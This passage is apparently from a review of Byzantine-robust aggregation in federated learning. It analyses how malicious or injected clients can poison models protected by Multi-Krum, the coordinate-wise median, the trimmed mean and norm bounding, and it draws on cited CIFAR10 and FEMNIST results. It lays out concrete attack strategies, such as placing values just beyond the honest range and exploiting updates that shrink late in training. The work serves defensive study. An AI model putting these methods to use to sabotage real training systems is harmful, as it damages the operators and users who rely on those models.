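Once malicious updates pass the filter, Multi-Krum gives them more influence than plain averaging would, because it averages fewer updates. With 25 updates per round, as in the CIFAR10 experiments, the selection condition is 25 − c > 2m + 2, so the server keeps at most 22 − 2m updates and discards at least 2m + 3, more than twice the number of malicious ones. If the discarded updates are all honest, the malicious share of the average rises from m/25 to m/(22 − 2m).

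| Malicious updates among 25 | Share of the updates received | Most updates the server can keep | Share of the average if all malicious updates pass | Shift needed to cancel the honest progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18 | 2/18, or 11% | 9 times the honest average |
| 5 | 20% | 12 | 5/12, or 42% | 2.4 times |
| 7 | 28% | 8 | 7/8, or 88% | 1.1 times |

The last column assumes that the attacker pushes directly against the honest average and that the honest updates the server keeps have that same average. Under plain averaging, the shifts would have to be 12.5, 5 and 3.6 times the honest average. With eight malicious updates, the server keeps at most six updates, all of which could be malicious.

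These shares are worst-case calculations, not measurements. They assume that the server keeps the largest set the condition permits and that this set includes every malicious update. If the server kept a smaller set that still included them all, their share would be higher. The hybrid attacker does aim to get every malicious update selected, and each one selected can take the place of an honest one.

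The honest updates that malicious ones displace tend to come from clients with unusual data. Bareilles and colleagues use such a case to prove their lower bound on Multi-Krum's error. In a version with 25 updates and a one-parameter model, 15 honest clients send 0, five honest clients send −1 and five malicious clients send 0.99. The quicker version of Multi-Krum, set to keep 20 updates, drops the five at −1 because the malicious ones are slightly closer to the majority. The honest average is −0.25, but the rule returns about +0.25, so the model moves about the right distance in the opposite direction.

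### Results on CIFAR10

The next table gives the attack impact under Multi-Krum in percentage points, measured from the 83.44% accuracy reached without an attack.

| Malicious rate | Blind fakes only | Hybrid, 1 compromised client | Hybrid, 3 compromised clients | Hybrid, 5 compromised clients | All malicious clients compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 13.32 | 20.79 | 20.97 | 21.40 |
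| 10% | 1.32 | 35.20 | 46.74 | 47.79 | 49.29 |
| 20% | 3.55 | 58.73 | 59.65 | 60.34 | 60.37 |
| 30% | 8.15 | 63.22 | 63.54 | 63.58 | 64.13 |

Adding more blind fakes does little to make up for not knowing what honest updates look like. An attacker with 429 blind fakes (a malicious rate of 30%) did less damage than one with 52 injected clients and a single compromised one (a rate of 5%). Mozaffari and colleagues conclude that Multi-Krum easily detects and excludes fakes created without knowledge of the data. The small losses that remain may come partly from the honest updates that Multi-Krum also discards. With seven malicious updates in a round, for example, it uses at most eight of the 18 honest ones.

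The first compromised client accounts for most of the gain in impact. At a malicious rate of 10%, an attacker with one compromised client and 110 injected ones achieved 71% of the impact of an attacker with 100 compromised clients. Three compromised clients brought this to 95%. Going from three to five added only about one point, less than the variation between runs with three. At rates of 20% and 30%, the hybrid attacks differed from one another by less than two points, and even one compromised client gave at least 97% of the full impact.

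The extra data thus mattered most when there were few malicious clients. The share calculation suggests why. With two malicious updates in a round, the attacker controls perhaps a ninth of the average, so it has to shift its updates as far as Multi-Krum will accept, which requires a good estimate of how honest updates vary. With five or more, the attacker has enough weight that a smaller shift does nearly as much harm. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, and the impacts at high rates are also close together because accuracy has little further to fall. At 30%, the hybrid attacks left the model with about 20% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

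These losses occurred even though the server knew m exactly. Suppose it had to guess, and assumed two malicious updates when eight arrived. It would keep 18 updates when only 17 were honest, so at least one malicious update would enter the average however remote it was. The blind attack would then work too, since its updates can be a million times the normal size. If the server assumed ten, it would be safe from remote fakes in most rounds but would keep only two updates. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) lists this need for prior knowledge among the main limitations of Krum and Multi-Krum, along with their reliance on honest updates forming a dense cluster. In its experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy fluctuated sharply under both rules even when the malicious clients only swapped labels.

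### Changing the filter

Multi-Krum scores updates one at a time and does not check whether the selected set makes sense as a whole. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) criticises this because any malicious update that lies close to its neighbours will pass. But judging the whole set is not enough to stop an informed attacker. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked a rule that searches for the most compact group of n − m updates, an approach Blanchard and colleagues had rejected as too slow. Their malicious clients send identical updates that are no further from honest updates than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Replacing honest updates with these doesn't make the group any less compact, so compactness gives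 no basis for excluding them.

Another approach is to make the honest updates more alike before filtering. In the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and passes the group averages to the aggregation rule. This greatly improved Krum's accuracy on heterogeneous handwritten digits. But a single malicious update affects its whole group's average. If a server divides 25 updates into 12 pairs and one single, five malicious updates can affect five of the 13 groups, so the affected share can rise from 20% to 38%. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 inputs to tolerate f malicious ones, so 13 groups are just enough.

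El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed Bulyan, which selects updates with a rule such as Krum and then discards extreme values in each parameter separately. This prevents an attacker from hiding one very large change in a single parameter. But Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg found that their attack still worked against Bulyan, because it makes only a small change to each parameter and leaves no extreme values to discard.

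## The median and the trimmed mean can be shifted from inside the honest range

Multi-Krum accepts or rejects each update as a whole, whereas the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean combine the updates one parameter at a time. For each parameter, the server sorts the n values it receives. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. The trimmed mean drops the b lowest and the b highest values and averages the other n − 2b. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to choose b, and if b is smaller than the number of malicious updates, an arbitrarily large value can stay in the average.

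### What the original analysis proved

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurately a model can be trained with these two rules. Suppose n clients hold s examples each, and a share α of the clients is malicious. For problems whose error surface is a single bowl with one lowest point, they proved that training with the trimmed mean ends within a distance of order

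α/√s + 1/√(ns)

of the best parameters, provided the server trims a share close to α from each end. For the median there is an additional term, 1/s.

The factor 1/√s measures how much one client's gradient varies because it has only s examples. The attacker contributes this variation multiplied by the malicious share. The term 1/√(ns) is the error of learning from ns examples, which would remain without an attacker. Yin et al. also proved that no algorithm can do better than the sum of these two terms, apart from constants and similar factors. The median matches that limit when each client has at least as many examples as there are clients.

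Federated learning rarely meets the conditions of these theorems. As in the proof for Krum, all clients must draw their data from the same source. Very large gradient values must also be rare, and this condition is stricter for the trimmed mean than for the median. The error bound for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the theorem for the median requires more than four clients per parameter. A network with a million parameters would therefore need over four million clients in every round.

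In the same paper's experiments, Yin and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits at random among ten machines, one of which trained on swapped labels (0 for 9, 1 for 8 and so on). Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under plain averaging, but only to 87.4% under the median and 90.7% under the trimmed mean. This attack was mild because the malicious machine trained normally on its false labels and did not tailor its update to the aggregation rule.

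### An example with seven values

Suppose five honest clients send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for one parameter. The mean and the median are both 1. Two malicious clients then send −1 each, so the sorted list becomes −1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3. The median is now 0. A trimmed mean with b = 2 drops the two lowest and two highest values, leaving −1, 0 and 1, which also average 0. The parameter should have risen by 1 but does not move, even though both malicious values lie within the honest range and the server removed as many values from each end as there were attackers.

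Trimming fails here because the server cuts both ends of the list while the attacker uses only one. The cut at the low end offsets the two malicious values, but the cut at the high end removes two honest values with nothing to offset their loss. In general, if m malicious values lie at or below the lowest honest one and the server trims m from each end, the output is the average of the honest values without the m highest. Similarly, m extra values at the bottom of the list move the median down by m/2 places.

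Both outputs still satisfy the guarantee for robust rules. Their squared error is half the honest variance, and even an ideal rule must allow a squared error of up to two thirds of that variance here.

More extreme values would not help the attacker. If the two malicious clients had each sent −1,000, both rules would still have returned 0. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao et al., 2019) showed that any values beyond the honest extreme, on the harmful side, shift the trimmed mean as far as possible. This limits the attacker but also explains why blind fakes are much more effective here than against Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum excludes updates far from the others, whereas −1,000 has exactly the same effect as −1 under the median and the trimmed mean.

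### How large the shift can be

The shift depends on how much the honest clients' values differ. If the five honest values were −19, −9, 1, 11 and 21, their mean would still be 1, but two malicious values of −19 would bring both the median and the trimmed mean to −9. If all five honest clients sent 1, two attackers could not change either result. Fang and colleagues found the same tendency in their experiments, where the error of models trained with these rules rose as the clients' data became more different, both with and without an attack.

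The next table gives the average shift for 25 updates, assuming that the honest values follow a bell curve, that all malicious values lie below them, and that the server trims exactly the right number. The unit is the standard deviation of the honest values.

| Malicious updates among 25 | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

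The median does better in this calculation, but it can do much worse when the honest clients' values form two separate groups. Suppose 11 honest clients send 1 and nine send −1, so the honest average is 0.1. If five malicious clients also send −1, the trimmed mean is −0.2 and the median is −1.

An experiment in *A Little Is Enough* suggests that shifts of this size can be harmful. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg raised every parameter in every client's update by a fixed number of standard deviations, so that the combined model moved by exactly that amount in each round. They did not work out which direction would do the most harm. A shift of half a standard deviation cut the best accuracy of a small CIFAR10 model from 59.6% to 28.4%. On handwritten digits, the same shift lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 89.0%. Baruch et al. attribute the difference to the easier task, on which clients soon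 agree about the right direction and leave the attacker less room.

These rules can do worse than plain averaging against small, coordinated shifts, although plain averaging still fails against a single huge value. If five of 25 clients send values one standard deviation below the honest mean, the plain average moves by 0.2 standard deviations, but the median and the trimmed mean move by about 0.3. *A Little Is Enough* reports a test in which 20% of the clients shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The CIFAR10 model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging and 45% under a version of the trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median.

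The attacker can repeat the shift in every parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters whose honest deviations are unrelated. Honest updates differ by about one standard deviation along any one direction. But a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in each parameter adds up to 0.3 × √1,000,000 = 300 standard deviations along a single direction. A server that checks each parameter separately cannot detect this combined shift. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) states more generally that if the server knows only a limit on the variance in each direction, the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Methods that examine all parameters together can avoid this growth.

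The shift also recurs in every round. Early in training it mostly slows learning, but later, when honest clients' updates are small, it can stop progress. The attacker must keep pushing in a consistent direction, though, or the shifts partly cancel between rounds. *XFED* (2026) notes this weakness in earlier attacks.

### What the benign reference adds

Since all sufficiently extreme values have the same effect, the attacker's main decision is whether to push each parameter up or down. A blind attacker decides this without knowing what the honest clients will send. Suppose a model has two parameters and the honest clients send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for each, so the median update is (1, 1). The blind attacker's random base model lies far below the current model in the first parameter and far above it in the second. Two malicious clients then shift the median to 0 in the first parameter and to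 2 in the second. This changes the direction of the update, but the model still moves as far along the honest direction as it would have without the attack. An attacker whose benign reference is close to (1, 1) pushes both parameters down, which shifts both medians to 0, and the model does not move.

At the start of training, a random base model gives the wrong direction for about half of the parameters. Even a modest amount of real data improves on this. Fang and colleagues tested an attack on a neural network trained on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean. With 20% of the clients compromised and no view of the other clients' updates, they guessed the honest direction correctly for 72% of the parameters when there were 50 clients and for 76% when there were 100. With 100 clients, the attack raised the network's error rate from 6% to 14%. An attacker who could see every honest update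 raised it to 23%, while random noise raised it only to 7%.

Fang and colleagues also tried an attack that pushes the model as far as possible, regardless of the honest direction. It worked well against Krum, but it did much less damage against the median and the trimmed mean than an attack that pushes against the honest direction.

The attacker can also use the benign reference to locate the honest values. Under these two rules, this helps the attacker avoid detection more than it increases the damage. A value of −1,000 would stand out if the server ran any additional check, but a value just outside the honest range looks fairly normal. Fang and colleagues therefore place their malicious values three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean, which is usually just outside the honest range.

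The hybrid attack with copied photographs may have done less damage than blind fakes under both rules because its malicious values were too close to the honest average to shift the output fully, whereas the blind attacker's huge values always shifted it fully. If so, larger values could have made the attack much stronger with the same stolen photographs, but Mozaffari and his co-authors did not test this.

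### Results on CIFAR10

The table gives the attack impact in percentage points, as measured by Mozaffari and colleagues. Without an attack, the median reached 76.05% accuracy and the trimmed mean 83.66%.

| Rule and malicious rate | Blind fakes only | Hybrid, 1 compromised client | Hybrid, 3 compromised clients | Hybrid, 5 compromised clients | All malicious clients compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
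| Median, 5% | 12.11 | 26.97 | 27.20 | 27.40 | 28.04 |
| Median, 10% | 27.01 | 42.52 | 41.69 | 42.57 | 42.95 |
| Median, 20% | 43.27 | 62.76 | 64.34 | 64.56 | 65.44 |
| Median, 30% | 50.64 | 66.02 | 66.05 | 66.05 | 66.05 |
| Trimmed mean, 5% | 23.71 | 33.47 | 35.88 | 41.76 | 39.41 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 39.78 | 54.24 | 55.10 | 55.77 | 55.83 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% | 51.17 | 63.05 | 63.16 | 63.35 | 73.66 |
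| Trimmed mean, 30% | 58.10 | 73.66 | 73.65 | 73.66 | 73.66 |

At a malicious rate of 10%, blind fakes lowered accuracy by 27 points under the median and 40 under the trimmed mean, but by only 1.3 under Multi-Krum. Under the median and the trimmed mean, an attacker who had compromised 100 real clients lowered accuracy by only about 16 points more than the blind fakes did.

One compromised client was enough to gain most of those 16 points. With one compromised client and 110 injected ones, the hybrid attacker gained 15.5 points over the blind attack under the median and 14.5 under the trimmed mean. That is 99% and 97% of the full impact, compared with 71% for the same attacker under Multi-Krum. This difference fits the explanation above, since the attacker must estimate quite precisely how far an update can stray to get past Multi-Krum, but mostly needs to know only the direction in which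 each parameter is moving to shift the median. Even a generator trained on one client's photographs may be enough to estimate that direction.

At 5%, the hybrid attacker with five compromised clients did more damage under the trimmed mean than an attacker with 50 compromised clients and no fakes (41.76 points against 39.41). This difference is probably due to chance, since the hybrid result had a standard deviation of 3.4 points across only five random seeds, and it would be surprising if synthetic images worked better than real ones. Chance probably also explains the slight dip at 10% under the median, where three compromised clients did less damage than one.

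Results at 20% varied even more. Under the trimmed mean, the hybrid attackers left the model with about 20% accuracy, while full compromise reduced it to 10%, the level of guessing. The standard deviations were between four and six points, perhaps because some runs collapsed completely and others did not. At 30%, all the hybrid attackers reduced accuracy to about 10% under both rules, so their results can no longer be told apart.

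The random choice of clients also matters when 30% of them are malicious. On average, seven or eight of the 25 clients in a round are malicious, but in about one round in 57 there are 13 or more. The attacker then has a majority and can set the median to any value, even without knowing the honest updates. One such round could ruin the model, and about 35 would be expected over 2,000 rounds. This may account for some of the damage that blind fakes did at 30%.

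Attack impacts are mostly smaller for the median than for the trimmed mean, partly because the median starts from a lower accuracy. With no attack, the model trained with the median was 7.6 points less accurate. With 10% of clients malicious, it was four to six points more accurate, depending on the attacker. An operator who chose the median would therefore lose more accuracy in normal operation than they would gain under an attack of that size. At 20%, the median did worse than the trimmed mean against all three hybrid attackers, although these results varied the most between seeds.

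A server with some clean data can do better. Fang and colleagues tested a check in which the server measures how each update affects the model's loss on 100 clean examples and removes the most harmful updates before applying the aggregation rule. With a simple digit classifier and 20% of clients compromised, their attack had raised the error rate from 12% to 23% under the trimmed mean and from 13% to 19% under the median. The check brought both back to their original levels. However, the attacker had designed the updates only to defeat the trimmed mean and did not try to get past the check.

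## Norm bounding limits the size of updates but not their direction

Multi-Krum discards whole updates, and the trimmed mean discards individual values. Norm bounding, also called norm clipping, discards nothing. The server chooses a threshold τ (tau), shrinks every longer update until its length is exactly τ, and averages all the updates. An update u enters the average as

u · min(1, τ/‖u‖).

Shrinking an update does not change its direction. With a norm bound τ of 0.5, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.3, 0.4). If the server averages 25 updates, a single client can contribute a vector of length at most 0.5/25 = 0.02 to the average, however large an update it sends. The server can apply this bound without knowing how many clients are malicious.

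Unlike a filter, norm bounding lets every malicious update into the average but limits how far each can move it in one round. Even if all 25 clients in a round were malicious, they could move the average no further than τ from zero, whereas a malicious majority can set the median to any value.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, first considered a server that ignores updates whose norm exceeds a threshold. They then assumed that the attacker knows the threshold and stays within it, so ignoring larger updates and shrinking them limit the attacker equally. They tested the defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. One of the 30 clients in each round was malicious and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a threshold of 5 did not stop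 it. They offered no method for choosing the threshold.

Norm bounding also works when the server cannot read individual updates. Many systems use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the combined update. Filters must compare updates, which takes a lot of computation when the updates are encrypted. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each client instead attaches a cryptographic proof that the norm of its hidden update does not exceed the threshold.

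Norm bounding does not meet the guarantee for robust rules, however large κ is. The guarantee requires that when all honest clients send the same update, the server returns exactly that update. With norm bounding, the server shortens the honest update if it is longer than τ, and if the honest update is zero, malicious updates still move the average. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed threshold breaks the guarantee even if the server passes the shortened updates to a robust rule instead of averaging them.

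### Malicious updates gain weight as training converges

Honest updates usually get shorter as the model improves because less remains to correct, but malicious clients have no reason to shorten theirs. Mozaffari and colleagues measured update lengths while training on CIFAR10 with a threshold τ of 0.5, 1,000 honest clients and 112 blind fake clients. The fake clients' updates exceeded the threshold in every round, so the server shortened them to 0.5. The honest updates eventually fell below 0.5, and after about round 1,500 of 2,000 the malicious updates had noticeably more influence on the average.

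Suppose a late round includes 22 honest updates of length 0.2 and three malicious ones of length 0.5. The malicious clients make up 12% of the round but contribute 25% of the total update length (1.5 of 5.9). The table shows how this share depends on the honest updates and the threshold τ, assuming that malicious updates always have length τ.

| Length of each honest update before bounding | Malicious share of total length, τ = 0.5 | Malicious share of total length, τ = 2.0 |
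|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or more | 12% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 73% |

These shares understate the attacker's influence, because the malicious updates all point the same way while the honest ones partly cancel. Suppose each honest update has length 0.2 and moves the model 0.05 in a direction that all honest clients share. The shared parts add up to 22 × 0.05 = 1.1, and the rest mostly cancels because it differs from client to client. If the three malicious clients push directly against the shared direction, they contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the average update moves the model backwards by 0.4/25 = 0.016. Early in training, when the server cuts every update to length 0.5, honest updates with the same proportions contribute 22 × 0.125 = 2.75, and the model still moves forwards.

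The late rise in weight cannot fully explain why fake clients do so much damage under norm bounding, though Mozaffari and colleagues use it as their explanation. With 10% blind fakes, the model's best accuracy at any point in training was 52.52%, compared with 78.86% without an attack, so it must have been doing badly throughout the first 1,500 rounds too.

The early damage probably comes from the blind attack's constant pull towards one base model. With 10% of clients malicious, an average round includes 2.5 of them, and together they push the model by 2.5 × 0.5/25 = 0.05 (if the server's learning rate is 1). If nothing opposed these pushes, they would add up to 75 over 1,500 rounds, or 150 times the longest update the server accepts.

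Honest clients counter the attack because their updates grow larger again when the model is damaged and there is more to correct. Allouah and colleagues observed this on heterogeneous handwritten-digit data. But the threshold τ also applies to these corrections, so a low τ limits the recovery as well as the attack.

### Choosing the threshold on CIFAR10

With no attack, the model reached 83.68% accuracy at a threshold τ of 2.0, about the same as with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. At a τ of 0.5, it reached only 78.86%. The lower threshold shortens many honest updates early on, which slows training. It also removes differences in update length that reflect how much each client had to correct.

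The attack impacts below, in percentage points, are from the experiments of Mozaffari and colleagues.

| Threshold and malicious rate | Blind fakes only | Hybrid, 1 compromised client | Hybrid, 3 compromised clients | Hybrid, 5 compromised clients | All malicious clients compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5, 5% | 7.80 | 9.13 | 11.16 | 13.29 | 14.41 |
| τ = 0.5, 10% | 26.34 | 29.40 | 32.64 | 34.07 | 37.13 |
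| τ = 0.5, 20% | 51.31 | 56.81 | 66.84 | 68.86 | 68.86 |
| τ = 0.5, 30% | 53.59 | 68.84 | 68.86 | 68.86 | 68.86 |
| τ = 2.0, 5% | 44.13 | 61.54 | 71.40 | 73.68 | 73.68 |
| τ = 2.0, 10% | 58.03 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 |
| τ = 2.0, 20% | 68.20 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 |
| τ = 2.0, 30% | 69.05 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 | 73.68 |

The higher threshold gave almost no protection. At a malicious rate of 10%, every hybrid attack reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, even with only one compromised client. Even blind fakes at a rate of 5% lowered accuracy by 44 points, more than they did under any of the other rules. The losses on FEMNIST were much smaller at both thresholds.

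The lower of these two thresholds reduces accuracy by 4.8 points in normal operation. Under a blind attack at 10%, it raises accuracy by almost 27 points, from 25.65% to 52.52%. The lower threshold therefore gives higher accuracy on average if the chance of such an attack is above about 15%. Mozaffari and colleagues did not test thresholds below 0.5, so a better compromise may exist.

Knowing what honest updates look like helps the attacker less under norm bounding than under the other rules, because norm bounding accepts every update and the attacker needs no information to get past it. At a τ of 0.5 and a rate of 10%, blind fakes achieved 71% of the impact of full compromise. The first compromised client added only three points, compared with about 15 under the median and 34 under Multi-Krum. The very large factor λ in the blind attack doesn't weaken it, since the server shortens the update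 without changing its direction.

Information from compromised clients still helps the attacker choose a more harmful direction under norm bounding. Going from one compromised client to three increased the attack's impact by another three points, but made no difference under the median. A likely reason is that norm bounding, unlike the median, gives the attacker a fixed length to distribute over all the parameters, so any length used in a harmless direction is wasted. A better estimate of the honest update reduces that waste.

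The lower threshold did well against informed attackers when few clients were malicious. With 10% of clients malicious and five of them compromised, model accuracy was 44.79%, compared with 35.65% under Multi-Krum and 33.48% under the median. With 20% malicious, the same kind of attacker reduced accuracy to 10% under the lower threshold, compared with 23% under Multi-Krum.

This dependence on the malicious rate helps explain why earlier work judged norm bounding more favourably. Lycklama and colleagues, citing *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe it as highly effective against untargeted attacks in practice, but they assume that the attacker controls less than 5% of the clients in a round. Injecting clients makes higher rates practical. Norm bounding may also fail to stop backdoors even when the rate is low. In *Hammer and Anvil*, one malicious client among 20 scaled its update exactly to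 the threshold and made a CIFAR10 model misclassify about 90% of the images carrying the trigger. A threshold low enough to stop this would have greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Would a falling threshold help?

A server could lower the threshold as honest updates shrink, such as by using the median update length in each round. In the example with 22 honest and three malicious updates, this sets the threshold at 0.2. The malicious clients then contribute 0.6 instead of 1.5, and their share of the total length returns to 12%. The honest clients' shared 1.1 is now larger than the malicious 0.6, so the model moves forwards by 0.5/25 = 0.02. It would move by 0.044 without the malicious updates, so the attacker still cancels more than half of the progress. A falling threshold removes the extra weight that malicious updates gain late in training, but it doesn't change the direction they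 share.

Privacy research produced several thresholds of this kind. Systems that add random noise to protect clients' data must first limit the length of each update, and a threshold that is too high requires too much noise. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), each client also reports whether its update is within the current threshold, and the server adjusts the threshold until a chosen share of updates fall within it. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the median update length in one round as the threshold for the next, because a fixed value cannot adapt to the different stages of training.

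A malicious minority can shift such a threshold only slightly. If the server aims for half of all clients to be below the threshold and 10% always claim to be above it, it settles at the 56th percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th. If 30% do, it settles at the 71st. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) relies on this resistance but takes the median over all rounds so far, which reacts slowly. If lengths fall steadily over 2,000 rounds, the threshold in the last round is roughly the typical length from round 1,000, so malicious updates can still be much longer than honest ones.

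The median of a single round reacts quickly, but malicious clients control it when they happen to make up at least 13 of the 25 clients. They can then raise the threshold as far as they like, which turns norm bounding back into a plain average. At a malicious rate of 20%, the chance of this happening at least once in 2,000 rounds is about one half. A fixed cap on the threshold would limit the damage.

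Allouah and colleagues designed a threshold specifically against attackers. If the server must withstand f malicious updates among n, it shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down. With 25 updates and three malicious ones, k is 5, so the sixth-longest update sets the threshold. Since k is never smaller than f, malicious clients cannot raise the threshold above the length of the longest honest update. In tests on handwritten digits, the threshold fell as training converged and rose again whenever the average honest update grew, so it did not hold back corrections the way a fixed schedule of falling thresholds might.

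The adaptive threshold also did better than a fixed one. With 15 clients, three of them malicious, and honest clients holding very different digits, the model reached 75% accuracy under the worst of five attacks, compared with 25% at a fixed threshold of 2. That had been the best fixed threshold tested on somewhat less heterogeneous data. On CIFAR10 with 16 honest clients and one malicious client, adding the adaptive threshold raised the worst-case accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 43.4% to 69.4%.

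These results are encouraging, but they do not show how norm bounding would perform against the hybrid attack. Allouah and colleagues applied their threshold before a robust rule that first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, and every client took part in every round. Mozaffari and colleagues averaged the shortened updates directly and tested only fixed thresholds.

Adaptive thresholds can also fail without an attacker. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes a German next-word model that made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds with adaptive clipping. For a British English model, the estimated threshold levelled off, and the developers could fix it at 5. If honest updates stop shrinking in this way, an adaptive threshold offers little advantage over a well-chosen fixed one.

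## How the loss changes with the malicious rate and the mix of clients

On CIFAR10, a hybrid attacker with a few compromised clients does nearly as much damage as an attacker whose malicious clients are all compromised. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, the gap between the two widens as the malicious rate rises. With 30% of clients malicious, full compromise lowered the accuracy of a model protected by Multi-Krum by almost 40 percentage points, while the hybrid attacks lowered it by about 25.

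The table gives the attack impact on FEMNIST in percentage points, as measured by Mozaffari and colleagues. Each hybrid entry shows the smallest and largest impact among attackers with 4, 11 and 17 compromised clients out of 3,400. The percentages in brackets are accuracies without an attack.

| Aggregation rule | Attacker | 5% malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (84.29%) | Blind fakes | 1.00 | 2.48 | 5.81 | 9.85 |
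| | Hybrid | 2.16–2.25 | 4.72–5.27 | 10.68–11.17 | 21.78–27.96 |
| | All compromised | 2.41 | 6.03 | 14.36 | 32.02 |
| Trimmed mean (87.52%) | Blind fakes | 2.62 | 4.88 | 9.48 | 14.41 |
| | Hybrid | 3.48–3.79 | 7.08–8.14 | 15.43–17.19 | 29.24–33.32 |
| | All compromised | 4.01 | 8.81 | 19.39 | 47.17 |
| Multi-Krum (87.45%) | Blind fakes | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.85 |
| | Hybrid | 1.19–1.58 | 4.63–5.87 | 11.57–15.74 | 25.10–25.51 |
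| | All compromised | 1.99 | 5.72 | 18.06 | 39.62 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 0.5 (86.35%) | Blind fakes | 0.73 | 2.45 | 6.02 | 14.73 |
| | Hybrid | 0.89–1.21 | 2.77–3.53 | 6.76–7.61 | 16.47–16.79 |
| | All compromised | 2.34 | 4.89 | 11.88 | 29.92 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 2.0 (87.49%) | Blind fakes | 1.44 | 3.72 | 7.54 | 17.04 |
| | Hybrid | 1.79–1.93 | 4.09–4.59 | 8.50–9.77 | 17.14–17.61 |
| | All compromised | 3.03 | 5.99 | 14.21 | 34.58 |

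(For Multi-Krum at 5%, the study prints an impact of 1.98 for the attacker with 17 compromised clients. The accuracies differ by only 1.58, which is the figure used here.)

### Steep then flat on CIFAR10, slow then steep on FEMNIST

Under Multi-Krum with full compromise, the CIFAR10 model lost 49 points at a malicious rate of 10% and only 15 more when the rate rose to 30%. The FEMNIST model lost 6 points at 10% and another 34 at 30%.

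Part of the flattening on CIFAR10 comes from the floor at 10% accuracy, where the model is guessing. Of the 80 CIFAR10 results for hybrid and fully compromised attackers, 29 lie within 0.1 percentage points of that floor. These attackers all reached it at a malicious rate of 10% under a norm bound of 2.0, and by 30% under the median and the trimmed mean, so the results at those rates can't show any difference between them. Multi-Krum's curve also flattens, but at about 20% accuracy. Since the study records the best accuracy during training, that level may reflect what the model learned in the early rounds.

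On CIFAR10, the close match between hybrids and full compromise is meaningful at low malicious rates. At 5%, the model under the median still classified almost half the inputs correctly, well above chance, and the hybrids achieved 96% to 98% of the impact of full compromise. At 30%, both attacks reduce the model to guessing, so their similar results don't show how the attacks compare.

On FEMNIST, differences between the mixes remain visible at every malicious rate because accuracy stays well above chance. Its lowest accuracy in the study is 40.35%, while random guessing among 62 equally common classes would give less than 2%.

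The mix of clients also changes which rule looks best. Against blind fakes at 30%, Multi-Krum kept 85.6% accuracy, while norm bounding at 2.0 kept only 70.5%. Against the hybrid attacker with 17 compromised clients, Multi-Krum fell to 61.9%, while norm bounding stayed at 69.9%. An operator who tested the rules only against blind fakes would have chosen Multi-Krum, and its accuracy under the hybrid attack would have been eight points lower than with norm bounding.

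### Why the hybrid attack falls short on handwriting

The smaller losses on FEMNIST are consistent with the results of Khan and colleagues, who ran the STAT-OPT attack against the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than one point on the simple digits of MNIST but by about 50 points on CIFAR10, which they attribute to the difficulty of the task. Uneven data also helped the attacker. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, a more uneven split lowered accuracy from 80% to 59% under attack, but only from 88% to 86% without an attack. In the hybrid experiments, CIFAR10 was the harder task, and its average client held only 50 images, compared with about 198 on FEMNIST.

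This explains why FEMNIST models lose less overall, but not why hybrid attacks do less damage than full compromise. The gap is clearest under norm bounding with a threshold of 2.0. At a 30% malicious rate, the model loses 17.04 points to blind fakes, between 17.14 and 17.61 to hybrids, and 34.58 to full compromise. The hybrid attacker therefore gained almost nothing from its stolen data, although an attacker with plenty of real data did about twice the damage.

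Chance alone does not explain the gap. The full-compromise result for Multi-Krum at 30% has a standard deviation of 10.6 points over five seeds, so the true gap for that rule could be much smaller. But the other rules show a similar gap, and their full-compromise results have standard deviations of at most 2.6 points.

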